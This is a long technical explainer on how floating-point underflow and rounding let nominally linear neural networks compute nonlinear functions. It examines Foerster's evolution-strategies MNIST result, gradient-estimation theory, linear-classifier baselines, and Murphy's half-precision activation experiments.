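Few batches were affected, but on those the difference between the two gradients was much larger than the gradient itself. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a ResNet50 network reached about 75% accuracy with a slope of 0 at the corner, and 63% and 55% in two runs with a slope of 1. These results come from very few runs, all with a fixed learning rate. In other experiments, batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, and the Adam optimizer reduced the effect.

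These zeros appear when positive and negative terms of ordinary size cancel, not through underflow. The smallest nonzero inputs that Bertoin and colleagues recorded were between 10^-6 and 10^-8. Foerster's network produces exact zeros far more often, but a division creates them, and the library has only one gradient rule for division, so there is no slope at zero to choose.

Park and colleagues proved that a network's computed gradients can be unrelated to its outputs. Their first theorem covers networks of seven or more layers with common activation functions, including ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, in float32 and most other formats. For almost any choice of output values and almost any choice of gradients with respect to the input, some such network produces both exactly. A network could classify every image correctly while automatic differentiation returned a zero gradient for each one,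 which would hinder attacks that use gradients to find misleading inputs.

The proof adds two networks. One has the desired outputs, and multiplications by small weights reduce its gradient to zero. The other always outputs zero but has the desired gradient. A second theorem shows that the gradient can depend almost arbitrarily on the slope passed back from the loss, whereas in exact arithmetic the chain rule makes the two proportional. That construction needs at least 567 layers in float32.

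These theorems are existence results. The construction includes a separate detector for every possible input, which means about 4.2 billion detectors for a single float32 input in the range covered for ReLU. The theorems also do not apply to linear networks, because the proof needs an activation function whose slope varies, so that the backward pass can let some gradients through and block others. The identity activation has a slope of 1 everywhere.

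### How evolution strategies estimates a gradient

Evolution strategies avoids the backward pass. The family of methods dates from the 1970s, and Salimans, Ho and colleagues revived a simple version at OpenAI in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), six months before Foerster's post. The method needs only a function F that takes a list of parameters θ and returns a score. For MNIST, F can be the negative of the loss on a batch of images. The method has two settings, the noise level σ and the learning rate α.

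1. Draw n lists of random numbers, ε1 to εn, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each list has one number per parameter.
2. Run the network n times, with parameters θ + σε1, θ + σε2 and so on, and record the scores F1 to Fn.
3. Replace θ with θ + α × (F1 ε1 + … + Fn εn) / (nσ).
4. Repeat from step 1.

Variants with high scores pull θ towards their own noise more strongly than variants with low scores. The sum in step 3 estimates a true gradient,

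∇ E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε],

where E is the average over the random noise. The left side is the gradient of the average score of all the variants around θ, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a "Gaussian-blurred" version of F.

The formula holds even if F has jumps, because deriving it doesn't require differentiating F. The average score is the integral, over all parameter values z, of F(z) times the probability density of z in a normal distribution centred on θ. Changing θ changes only the density, which is smooth. The derivative of the density with respect to θ is the density times (z − θ)/σ². Since z = θ + σε, this factor equals ε/σ, which gives the right side of the formula.

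T is simple enough to work out exactly. If noise of standard deviation σ acts directly on its input v, the slope of the average output is

P(|v + σε| ≥ 0.5) + 0.5 × p(0.5) + 0.5 × p(−0.5),

where P is a probability and p is the density of the noisy input. The first term counts the noisy inputs that fall where T has slope 1. The other two account for the jumps, each 0.5 high.

At v = 0.3 with σ = 0.2, the nearer threshold is one standard deviation away. The probability of landing beyond it is 0.159, and the jump adds 0.605, for a total of 0.76. At v = 0, both thresholds are 2.5 standard deviations away and the total is 0.10.

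| Input v | Real slope of T | Slope in backpropagation | Smoothed slope, noise 0.2 | Smoothed slope, noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | none (jump) | 1 | 1.50 | 10.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

ES estimates these values by sampling. At v = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, a draw of ε = 0.5 gives an input of 0.4 and an output of 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. A draw of ε = 1.5 gives an input and output of 0.6 and adds 0.6 × 1.5 / 0.2 = 4.5. Most draws add nothing, but a few add a lot, and the average is 0.76.

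In Foerster's network the noise acts on the weights, and its effect on a unit's input adds up over the 784 pixels. For an average image with pixel values from 0 to 1, weight noise of 0.02 moves the input to each first-layer unit by about 0.19, and noise of 0.002 moves it by about 0.019. The last two columns of the table correspond roughly to these two settings. The post does not give the noise level or the number of variants.

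Evolution strategies can detect the jumps even at the smaller noise level. With weight noise of 0.002, about seven of the 512 first-layer units cross the threshold for each image and variant, and a batch contains many images. A unit whose input is well inside the threshold for one image gets no signal from that image, but it may be near the threshold for another.

ES can do little to train the biases in the second and third layers either. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, a bias at zero would need a draw 25 standard deviations from the mean to reach 0.5, so the estimated gradient for these biases is pure noise.

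### The cost of 669,706 parameters

Each run of Foerster's network gives evolution strategies (ES) a single score for estimating a gradient with 669,706 components. ES therefore needs many runs for every training step, and its estimate is still poor.

Antithetic sampling removes one source of error by evaluating variants in mirrored pairs, θ + σε and θ − σε. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, and small changes to the weights barely affect it, so every variant scores close to −2.3. Multiplying this constant by random noise would add a large random error to the sum, but within each pair the constant cancels and only the difference between the two scores remains. Salimans and colleagues used this method and also replaced the scores with their ranks, so that one extreme score could not dominate a step.

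Another technique, common random numbers, reduces communication between workers. Ten thousand lists of noise for Foerster's network take up about 27 gigabytes. If the workers generate their noise from shared random seeds, each worker can reconstruct the others' noise and needs to send only its score. With this method, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on one 18-core machine.

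Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient*, compared the ES gradient estimate with the exact gradient from backpropagation on MNIST. They used an ordinary ReLU network with 3,274,634 parameters, weight noise of 0.002 and 10,000 variants per step. The correlation between the estimate and the exact gradient averaged 3.9%, while the exact gradients of two different random batches had a correlation of about 39%. After 2,000 steps, ES reached 96.99% accuracy on the test images and SGD reached 98.69%.

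A weak correlation is enough because the errors point in random directions and largely cancel over many steps, while the correct part accumulates. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the right amount of random noise to the exact gradient reproduced the ES learning curve almost exactly, including its small fluctuations. They used this noisy gradient to predict the results of longer ES runs. After 40,000 steps, it reached 98.39% accuracy at a correlation of 4% and 98.99% at 20%, compared with 99.11% for SGD. A correlation of 20% required about 274,000 variants per step.

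If F is nearly linear over the range of the noise, m mirrored pairs in d dimensions give a correlation of about √(m / (m + d)). For 3,274,634 parameters, this is 3.9% with 5,000 pairs and 20% with 137,000 pairs. These figures match the measured values for 10,000 and 274,000 variants, which suggests that the variants came in mirrored pairs.

For Foerster's 669,706 parameters, the same formula gives 8.6% with 10,000 variants and 20% with about 56,000. These figures are rough guides because T's jumps make F less linear than in a ReLU network. Salimans and colleagues estimate that skipping backpropagation saves about two thirds of the computation for each run. On that basis, a step with 10,000 variants takes more than 3,000 times as much computation as a backpropagation step.

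Combining the results also takes time. Zhang and colleagues needed about 90 seconds per step on one processor to add up 10,000 lists of noise. The time is proportional to the number of parameters, so Foerster's network would need about 18 seconds. Zhang's group cut its time to 1.4 seconds without losing accuracy by changing only 5,000 parameters in each variant and using 50,000 variants to compensate.

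In another experiment, they scored each variant on its own random images instead of a shared batch, and accuracy after 2,000 steps rose from 96.99% to 97.44%. With this method, a smaller network (28,938 parameters) and 50,000 variants per step, ES reached 99%. They did not recommend ES for such tasks, where backpropagation gives the gradient with little extra computation. A network that depends on T is one of the few classifiers that might justify the extra computation of ES.

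The main burden on GPUs is that every variant has its own weight matrices. Sarkar and colleagues reduce it by building the noise for each matrix from two thin matrices. For the first layer of Foerster's network, the simplest version needs 784 + 512 = 1,296 random numbers per variant instead of 401,408. All variants can also share one multiplication by the original weights, with a small correction added for each. This sharing relies on the distributive law, which fails in floating-point arithmetic near 10^-38. In the second layer of Foerster's network, a TensorFlow operation could flush the correction to zero before adding it, so the code would have to scale the correction up first.

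### Solutions that tolerate noise

ES optimizes the average score of a cloud of variants, and this average can be highest somewhere other than at the best single set of parameters. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares ES with the finite-difference method, which estimates a slope by changing each parameter by a tiny amount. The comparison uses small test problems with two parameters, where every step is easy to plot.

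In one problem the score rises towards a strip where it is zero, and rises again beyond the strip. ES with noise of 0.18 crossed the strip because some variants landed on the far side and scored well. Finite differences and ES with less noise stopped at the edge. When the researchers removed the high scores beyond the strip, ES with noise of 0.18 stayed where it was. Finite differences with momentum, which carries a search forward in its previous direction, crossed the strip in the first case and entered the zero region in the second.

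High noise can also make ES perform worse. In a problem where the score rises along a narrowing path, ES with noise of 0.12 stopped before the end because too many variants landed off the path. In another problem, the best scores form a ring around a hole. ES with noise of 0.16 settled in the middle of the hole, where the score at that point was lowest but the average score of the variants around it was highest.

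The same tendency appeared in a network of about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated walking humanoid. Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks with each of three methods to a similar score, then added random noise to the weights and measured how much of the score remained. Networks trained with ES kept significantly more than those trained with a genetic algorithm or with TRPO, a gradient-based method. The test favoured ES somewhat, because its noise had the same standard deviation as the noise in ES training, 0.02. But the ES networks still kept more of their score than the genetic algorithm's networks did when the latter faced only the much weaker noise of their own training.

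T's flat region resembles the strip of zero score. A unit stuck inside the threshold gives no signal until some variant pushes it out, which happens more often with larger noise. In the one-unit example above, where the desired output is 0.2 and backpropagation leaves the weight hovering at 0.5, ES with noise of 0.2 moves the weight down to about 0.07, where the output is almost always 0, the best the unit can do.

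The "exclusive or" network shows what tolerance to noise means for T. Its second hidden unit has to return zero when one input is 1 and a nonzero value when both are. Any shared weight from 0.25 up to just under 0.5 works, with the last weight adjusted to match. At 0.4, the value chosen earlier, a single input leaves the unit 0.1 below the threshold. With weight noise of 0.1, about 16% of variants would wrongly switch the unit on for the input (0, 1). At 0.35, only 7% would, but the chance of wrongly switching it off for (1, 1) rises from 2% to 8%. Both networks have a loss of zero, so backpropagation does not favor either, but the average score over the noise is better near 0.35.

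How strongly ES favors robust weights depends on the noise level, σ. Sarkar and colleagues proved that when σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows, the ES update converges to the ordinary derivative, even for a broad class of functions with jumps. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so it doesn't give an exact cutoff for a particular network. For 669,706 parameters, 1/√d is about 0.0012, which is close to the 0.002 that Zhang and colleagues used and far below the 0.02 used in the humanoid experiments.

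A network that depends on T can also become tolerant of noise if its weights grow until nearly all activations are far above 0.5. Few variants then cross a threshold, but the network is almost linear. Salimans and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, to stop the parameters from outgrowing the noise. In Foerster's network, weight decay would also help to keep activations in the range where T is nonlinear.

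## The MNIST result and what it establishes

The evidence that training can make use of T comes from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues assembled in the late 1990s. Researchers usually train a classifier on 60,000 of the images (the training set) and measure its accuracy on the other 10,000 (the test set). The task is easy by modern standards. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) puts the best published test accuracy at 99.91% and human accuracy at an estimated 99.8%.

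### The reported accuracies

Foerster gives these figures for his network:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| ES, with activations kept near min | over 99% | 96.7% |

Backpropagation misclassified about 800 of the 10,000 test images and ES about 330. Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain a gap that large, because it shifts either accuracy by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points with a test set of this size. Variation between training runs, which comes from the starting weights and the noise in ES, is harder to judge because Foerster gives neither error bars nor the number of runs.

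The OpenAI post also leaves out most of what another researcher would need to repeat the experiment, including the number of variants per step, the noise level, the number of steps, the random seeds and the pixel scale. It does not include the trained weights either, so nobody can check the 96.7% by running the network.

The more serious omission concerns the baseline. Foerster calls it "the same linear network", but he mentions keeping the activations small only for the ES run. If the baseline ran at ordinary scale, the comparison changes both the optimizer and the scale of the activations, and half of the possible combinations have no result:

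| | Ordinary scale | Activations near min |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% / 92% (probably) | no result |
| ES | no result | over 99% / 96.7% |

Foerster attributes the improvement to "ES exploiting the nonlinearities", but these figures can't show whether it needed ES or only the small activations.

### What a linear classifier can reach

The missing runs matter much less for the basic claim that the trained network was nonlinear. If the function it actually computed had been linear, the network would have been a linear classifier, which computes ten scores, each a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and picks the digit with the highest score. The optimizer only chooses the weights, so it cannot make a linear network more accurate than the best linear classifier. An accuracy higher than any linear classifier can reach would therefore prove the claim.

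Softmax regression is the standard way to find a good linear classifier. It turns the ten scores s0 to s9 into probabilities and minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

log(e^s0 + e^s1 + … + e^s9) − s_correct.

The logarithm in the loss is a convex function of the scores, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The scores are linear in the weights, and subtracting a linear term preserves convexity, so the loss is convex in the weights. Any point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum, and training cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum.

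Foerster's three-matrix network lacks this guarantee because its scores contain products of weights. Saxe and colleagues found that deep linear networks can plateau for a long time in training before suddenly improving. In exact arithmetic, however, Foerster's network can represent every linear classifier of the 784 pixels, since its hidden layers are wider than its ten outputs, so the best loss it could reach is the same as for softmax regression.

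Published test accuracies for linear classifiers are close to Foerster's baseline. The tutorial *Multinomial logistic regression* reports 92.15% for softmax regression. *Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks* (2018) lists 88% for a simple linear classifier and 92.4% for one that also compares digits in pairs. Small differences are normal because researchers stop training at different points. In *A Theoretical and Experimental Study of a Novel Adaptive Learning Algorithm* (2026), three optimizers had reached different losses on this convex problem after 200 iterations.

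Reports of softmax regression tend to give only the test accuracy. Raschka's notebook *softmax regression* trains the classifier for just ten passes over the images. Foerster's 94% is a reasonable stand-in for the training accuracy, because his baseline approximates the same classifier and its test accuracy matches that of softmax regression.

Another linear classifier could in principle make fewer errors than softmax regression, because softmax regression minimizes the loss rather than the number of errors. A few badly written digits can pull a boundary away from the position that would classify the most images correctly.

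Hajnal's results show how little anyone has proved about the limits of linear classifiers on MNIST. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, he used a solver either to find a linear boundary that separates all training images of the two digits or to show that none exists. No boundary exists for seven pairs: 8 with 2, 3 or 5; 3 with 2 or 5; and 9 with 4 or 7. If a linear classifier labelled every 3 and every 5 correctly, the difference between its scores for 3 and 5 would separate the two digits, so every linear classifier must mislabel at least one image from each of these pairs. But mislabelling one 3, one 8 and one 9 would be enough to meet this condition for all seven pairs. The proof therefore guarantees only that a linear classifier makes at least three errors on the 60,000 images, while a classifier with 94% accuracy makes 3,600.

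The ceiling near 94% is therefore an empirical finding, but a strong one. Linear methods with different training criteria have all ended within a few points of each other, and a linear classifier with over 99% training accuracy would have to make fewer than 600 training errors, less than a sixth of the baseline's number.

Foerster does not say how many images he used to measure training accuracy, so the "over 99%" figure alone may not rule out a linear network. A linear classifier can fit a small set almost perfectly because it can weight each of 784 pixels separately. Even in the full test set of 10,000 images, Hajnal found a linear boundary separating each pair of digits. If the training figure came from a few hundred images that ES used throughout training, a linear network could have reached it. However, such a network would do badly on new images, and Foerster's reached 96.7% on the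 test set, more than four points above the best linear result listed here. The training and test figures together are hard to explain without a nonlinear network, provided that Foerster measured and reported them correctly.

### Four runs that would identify the cause

The accuracies do not show that flushing was the source of the nonlinearity, although the arithmetic makes it by far the most likely source. Four more runs would settle this and show whether ES was necessary.

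| Run | Prediction if flushing did the work | Meaning of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| ES at ordinary scale | at most about 94% training, 92% test | another nonlinearity, or a mistake in the code |
| Backpropagation with activations near min | disputed | above 94% and 92%, ES was not necessary |
| ES-trained weights with subnormals switched on | at most about 94% training, probably far less | the nonlinearity does not come from flushing |
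| ES-trained matrices multiplied into one | at most about 94% training, probably far less | a linear classifier can fit MNIST after all |

The simplest way to test ES at ordinary scale is to change the constant in the code from 2^125 to 2^100, which makes the network effectively linear, and repeat the training with the same settings. The accuracy would probably be slightly below that of softmax regression, because ES follows a noisy estimate of the gradient.

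Backpropagation at the small scale is the only run with a disputed outcome. Foerster expected it to fail, but the argument from straight-through estimators suggests that it would learn something from T. The network's structure also gives a reason to expect some learning, since the last layer's weights receive almost the correct gradient. The only threshold after them is the one on the final scores. Even if backpropagation trained the first two layers badly, it could learn to combine 512 hidden values that are already nonlinear functions of the image. The result would depend on the pixel scale, because large pixel values would leave the network almost linear.

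A result of 94% and 92% in this run would be ambiguous, because backpropagation might have failed to use T, or it might have increased the weights until most activations were outside the threshold, making the network nearly linear. For the same reason, the baseline's match with softmax regression suggests, but does not prove, that Foerster ran it at ordinary scale.

The other two runs need no new training. With subnormals switched on, the trained network computes the function its formula defines, apart from tiny rounding errors. Multiplying the matrices together gives the same function as a single layer, with weights W1 W2 W3 and constant b1 W2 W3 + b2 W3 + b3. The network and the single layer should therefore agree on nearly every image. If the network with subnormals stayed above 99% and the single layer did not, some other rounding effect would be responsible.

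In both cases, training accuracy should fall by at least five percentage points, or about 3,000 images. It would probably fall much further, because ES optimized the weights with T in place and never evaluated them without it. T also removes small biases in the second and third layers, so these may drift at random during training and would take effect once T was removed. A careful test would therefore evaluate the single layer both with and without these small biases.

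Another check would test the derivation of T directly by loading the trained weights into a network at ordinary scale, with PyTorch's Hardshrink function applied after each layer and to the later biases. If underflow has no other important effect, this network should give the same answers as the original.

The amount of computation is not a serious obstacle today. With 10,000 variants and 1,000 images, each ES step on this network takes about 7 trillion multiplications. A modern data-centre GPU should run a few thousand of these steps in hours.

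### Replications

The 2017 experiment seems to have no published replication, though one may exist unnoticed on a code-hosting site. Most later mentions only cite it. A commenter in the thread *Deep linear networks are okay*, on the forum of the AI company Numenta, found it "amazing that such a slight thing could have an effect" and wondered whether very small nonlinear activations might be useful in general. The blog post *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) lists Foerster's work as further reading but reports no experiment of its own.

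The closest test comes from Tom Murphy VII's *GradIEEEnt half decent*, published in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*. SIGBOVIK is a satirical conference at Carnegie Mellon University, but Murphy's experiments are real. He trained convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, using activation functions that only add constants and multiply by constants. These functions would be straight lines in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them nonlinear in 16-bit arithmetic. The most successful, grad1, multiplies its input 500 times by a number just below 1 and then scales the result back up.

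Murphy also multiplied his trained networks into a single layer, the last of the four runs above. His test accuracies on MNIST were:

| Activation function | Network as trained | Multiplied into one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 81.96% | 81.98% |
| Add 64, then subtract 64 | 82.66% | 82.01% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 39.19% |
| Leaky ReLU (nonlinear on paper) | 99.39% | not possible |

For the network with the identity activation, the two accuracies differ by two images in 10,000, about the difference expected from a network that makes no use of rounding. For the grad1 network, accuracy drops by 5,810 images. Murphy notes that this drop exaggerates how much the network gained from rounding. The written function of grad1 multiplies its input by about 1.037, while the executed function returns exactly 1 for an input of 1, so the single layer is not even a good linear approximation of the network.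 A comparison with a network that was linear throughout training is fairer.

Murphy's own linear network is a weak baseline, about ten points below softmax regression. One likely reason is that its output layer has no softmax. In *Least Squares Revisited* (2013), logistic regression consistently did better on MNIST than plain linear regression. Murphy also shifted the training images by up to two pixels, which probably hurts a linear classifier more than a convolutional network. Even so, grad1's 97.29% is well above the 92% of a well-trained linear classifier, so the conclusion holds.

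Murphy's result supports the general idea that a mathematically linear network can be nonlinear when a computer runs it. It does not confirm Foerster's numbers, because Murphy used 16-bit rounding at ordinary scale, a different architecture, and backpropagation with a gradient calculated from the executed function. Foerster appears to be the only person who has published a test of float32 underflow in a network trained on MNIST.

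### Comparison with ordinary small networks

Foerster's 96.7% is good for a linear network but mediocre for a neural network in general. *The Effects of Hyperparameters on SGD Training of Neural Networks* (2015) reports test errors of about 1.0% to 1.1% for ordinary fully connected networks, and often no training errors for those with softmax outputs. These are the best results from many settings, so they slightly overstate how well ordinary networks perform.

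| Classifier | Test accuracy | Test errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (*Multinomial logistic regression*) | 92.15% | 785 |
| Foerster's network, backpropagation | 92% | about 800 |
| Foerster's network, ES near min | 96.7% | about 330 |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (*Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks*) | 98.6% | 140 |
| Best fully connected networks, SGD (*The Effects of Hyperparameters on SGD Training of Neural Networks*) | 98.9% to 99.0% | 100 to 110 |

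The table also shows that MNIST leaves only a narrow range of accuracy for a test of this kind. According to *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020), linear classifiers and convolutional networks both exceed 90% on it, which makes it hard to measure what a more powerful network adds. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, would give a clearer answer. Murphy's linear network reached 41% on it, and the same network with leaky ReLU reached 73%.

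The network does not seem to have lacked capacity, since it fitted over 99% of the training images. Its accuracy was at least two percentage points lower on new images, about twice the drop for the best fully connected networks. The jumps in T may contribute to this drop, because a small change in a few pixels can push a hidden value across the threshold.

ES may account for some of the rest. Training a ReLU network of the same size with Foerster's ES settings would separate the effect of ES from that of T, but he did not report all of those settings.

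## Rounding at ordinary magnitudes as an activation function

Foerster's network depends on numbers near 10^-38 and on a setting that is off on many machines. Rounding has neither restriction, because almost every floating-point operation rounds its result, whatever the size of the inputs. A single rounding error is tiny relative to the rounded number, but two additions can make it as large as the activations.

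### Rounding to a whole number with two additions

In float32, computing (x + C) − C with C = 1.5 × 2^23 = 12,582,912 rounds x to the nearest whole number, whereas exact arithmetic would return x. Neighbouring float32 numbers between 2^23 and 2^24 are exactly 1 apart, so the addition returns a whole number. The subtraction is then exact.

Adding C = 12,582,912 to x = 2.7 gives an exact sum of 12,582,914.7, which float32 rounds to 12,582,915, and subtracting C leaves 3. For x = 0.3 the result is 0. Ties go to the even neighbour, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. The method works for any x up to 2^22 (about 4.2 million) in magnitude.

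The factor 1.5 puts C in the middle of the interval, so the sum can stay inside it for both positive and negative x. If C were 2^23, a negative x would push the sum below 2^23, where the spacing is 0.5, and negative inputs would round to multiples of 0.5 instead of whole numbers. A smaller constant gives finer steps. For example, C = 1.5 × 2^20 rounds x to a multiple of 1/8.

A linear network can do this with its biases alone, by adding C in one layer and −C in the next. That is enough for "exclusive or". Write s = x1 + x2 and R(v) = (v + C) − C, and let the output be

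f = s − 2 × R(0.4 s).

| s | 0.4 s | R(0.4 s) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

As written, the function is 0.2 s. The network needs a second hidden layer to subtract C before it adds the two terms. If it added 2C at the output instead, the sum would pass through numbers near 25 million, where float32 values are 2 apart, and the term s = 1 would be lost to rounding.

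No subnormal numbers occur here, so the network computes "exclusive or" with or without flush-to-zero.

### Filters that never decay to zero

Engineers met the same effect decades ago in recursive digital filters, which compute each output partly from the previous one. A simple filter multiplies its last output by 0.9 and adds the new input. When the input stops, the output should shrink towards zero. If the filter stores only whole numbers, it computes y = round(0.9 y) instead. Starting from 10, the outputs are

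10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 4, …

The product 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 is a tie, which rounds to the even number 4. Then 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 rounds back to 4, so the filter never reaches zero. If ties rounded away from zero, it would stop at 5.

The filter sticks when the multiplication removes less than half a step. For a multiplier a between 0 and 1, this happens when |y| is below 0.5 / (1 − a), which is 5 here. Engineers call this range the dead band. With a multiplier of −0.9, the output ends up alternating between 4 and −4. Engineers call both the constant and the alternating outputs zero-input limit cycles, because they persist with no input. In audio equipment, the alternating kind can produce a faint tone during silence. Leland Jackson, who analysed limit cycles in 1969, described a filter in its dead band as behaving as though its multiplier had magnitude exactly 1.

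### Chains of additions and multiplications in half precision

Tom Murphy VII, writing as Tom 7 (2023), built activation functions from this kind of error in *GradIEEEnt half decent*, whose MNIST results appeared in the previous section. The paper was written for the humorous conference of the Association for Computational Heresy and is full of jokes, but the experiments are real. Murphy released the source code without documentation. The paper does not cite Foerster's post, and Murphy says the idea came from a question he asked a professor about 20 years earlier.

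His rule is that a function may add constants, multiply by constants and add scaled copies of its input, but may not multiply two variables. He works in half precision, a 16-bit floating-point format with 10 fraction bits, for two practical reasons. Its rounding errors are about 8,000 times as large as those of float32, relative to the numbers involved. It also has only 65,536 bit patterns, so a program can compute any function of one number in advance for every possible input and store the results in a table of 131,072 bytes. Several chains of operations give curves that are not straight:

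| Chain of operations | Written function | Executed function |
|---|---|---|
| x + 128 − 128 | x | staircase, with steps of 1/8 above zero and 1/16 below |
| x × 100 × (1/100) | x | almost straight, with tiny irregularities |
| x × (1 − 1/2048), 500 times, then × 1.3232 | about 1.037 x | zigzag (grad1) |
| x − 4096 − x + 4096 | 0 | pulses of height 2 |

The staircase is uneven because its constant, 128, is a power of two. Starting from −1.5, for instance, the last chain computes −4097.5, which half precision rounds to −4096. Subtracting −1.5 gives −4094.5, which rounds to −4094, and adding 4096 gives 2. The same steps starting from −3 give 0.

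The pulses require x to appear twice. If a chain uses x once and only adds constants and multiplies by positive constants, increasing x can never decrease the output, because rounding preserves order.

### Why 500 multiplications make a zigzag

The most useful of these functions, grad1, depends on 1 − 1/2048, the largest half-precision number below 1. Multiplying a number by it reduces the number by between half and all of the gap between neighboring half-precision values, and rounding makes the reduction exactly one gap. Each multiplication therefore moves the number down to the next half-precision value, and 500 multiplications move it down 500 values.

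Between 0.5 and 1 each step is 1/2048, so 500 steps reduce an input of 1 to 1 − 500/2048 = 0.755859375, the value Murphy reports. In exact arithmetic it would fall to about 0.783. Below 0.5 the steps are half as large, so an input slightly above 0.5 takes most of its 500 steps at the smaller size and loses less.

Before the final multiplication, the curve has a slope of 1 where all 500 steps have the same size, and a slope of 1/2 where the steps cross a power of two. Multiplying by 1.3232 changes these slopes to about 1.32 and 0.66. As x goes from 0.5 to 1, grad1 rises slowly from 0.5 to 0.66 at x = 0.74, then quickly to 1. The pattern repeats between every pair of neighbouring powers of two, down to about 0.0001.

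Doubling the input of grad1 therefore doubles its output over most of the range, as with ReLU, so a designer does not have to control the size of the activations the way Foerster did for T.

The dead band seen in digital filters also occurs here. Near zero, half-precision numbers are 2^-24 apart. Half that spacing, divided by 1/2048, is 2^-14, or about 0.000061. This matches the limit Murphy gives, below which the multiplications leave a number unchanged.

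In float32 the corresponding constant is 1 − 2^-24, and each multiplication again moves a number down to the next representable value. Float32 has 8,192 times as many numbers between neighbouring powers of two, so the same zigzag would take about 4.1 million multiplications. The two-addition trick avoids this because a larger constant makes up for the higher precision.

### Giving backpropagation the missing slope

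Murphy trained his networks with backpropagation, which needs the slope of the activation function. His software calculates that slope from the function's output, not its input, so he built a table with one slope for each possible output of grad1. At the finest scale the function is a staircase whose slope is almost always zero, so he smoothed the table with a low-pass filter, which averages out rapid changes. The smoothed slope alternates between two levels, as expected from the step argument.

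For the staircase x + 64 − 64, which he calls plus64, he used a slope of 1, as the straight-through estimator does. He says it has 25 distinct outputs between −1 and 1, but the spacing of half-precision numbers implies 49. A constant of 128 would give 25.

Only the forward pass ran in half precision. The training weights and the backward pass stayed in float32 because an earlier version entirely in half precision worked badly. During training, the program looked up grad1 in its table, which gives the same values as the 501 multiplications and is much faster.

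Measuring the slope from the executed function gets around the difficulty the OpenAI post raised about differentiation libraries, and it let ordinary gradient descent make good use of rounding error. The same approach could work for T, with a smoothed slope that includes the jumps at ±0.5.

### Results on images and chess

Murphy compared several activation functions on each task, using the same architecture and initial weights. On MNIST, grad1 reached 97.29% accuracy, less than the S-shaped logistic (98.20%) and tanh (98.93%) functions. He also trained networks on colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and on chess positions. For chess, the network predicts how the chess program Stockfish rates a position, and accuracy is the share of positions in which the network and Stockfish favour the same side.

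| Activation function | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, multiplied into one layer | Chess | Chess, multiplied into one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 41.07% | 41.04% | 75.98% | 75.98% |
| plus64 | 43.60% | 32.76% | 75.41% | 75.78% |
| grad1 | 53.56% | 30.58% | 78.92% | 58.19% |
| Logistic | 56.83% | not possible | 72.05% | not possible |
| tanh | 67.82% | not possible | 78.53% | not possible |
| Leaky ReLU | 73.11% | not possible | 78.17% | not possible |

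On CIFAR-10, grad1 closed about 40% of the gap between the linear network and leaky ReLU. This is plausible because grad1's slope only varies between 0.66 and 1.32, while leaky ReLU's changes from 0.1 to 1. On chess, grad1 had the highest accuracy and the lowest error, but the best three functions are less than one percentage point apart and Murphy reports only one result for each. It is safer to conclude only that grad1 beat the linear network on all three tasks.

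The evidence for plus64 is weaker. The plus64 network gained 2.5 points over the linear network on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on MNIST, but lost 0.6 on chess. Murphy writes that multiplying it into one layer made it worse on every task, but in his chess results the single layer is slightly better. The weak results may come from the function or from the slope of 1 that he gave it, and he suggests that a smoothed slope might train better.

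He also turned the chess networks into players that choose the move leading to the best predicted position, without looking further ahead. A data collection mistake had removed every checkmate and stalemate from training, so he added rules for those cases. With these rules, the grad1 player did slightly better than a version of Stockfish that makes half of its moves at random. The leaky ReLU player was the strongest of his networks.

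Murphy then used longer chains to build much more complicated functions. One approximates x² with 112,204 additions and multiplications. Another produces random-looking bits at 25.8 bytes per second, and they pass all 106 tests of a standard suite for random number generators. He also wrote the logic operations of an 8-bit processor as half-precision additions and multiplications by constants, and used them to emulate the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System. The emulator runs Super Mario Bros. at 0.115 frames per second, with ordinary code still handling memory access and interrupts. Murphy reports that the first level takes 19,143 minutes, but 2,210 frames at that speed take about 19,200 seconds, or a little over five hours.

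### Language models in 8-bit integers

Foerster ended his 2017 post by suggesting further experiments with recurrent networks and language modeling. In November 2025 his group at Oxford published a recurrent language model without activation functions in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al.). They credit the post with inspiring them to remove the activation functions, but they used integer saturation instead of underflow.

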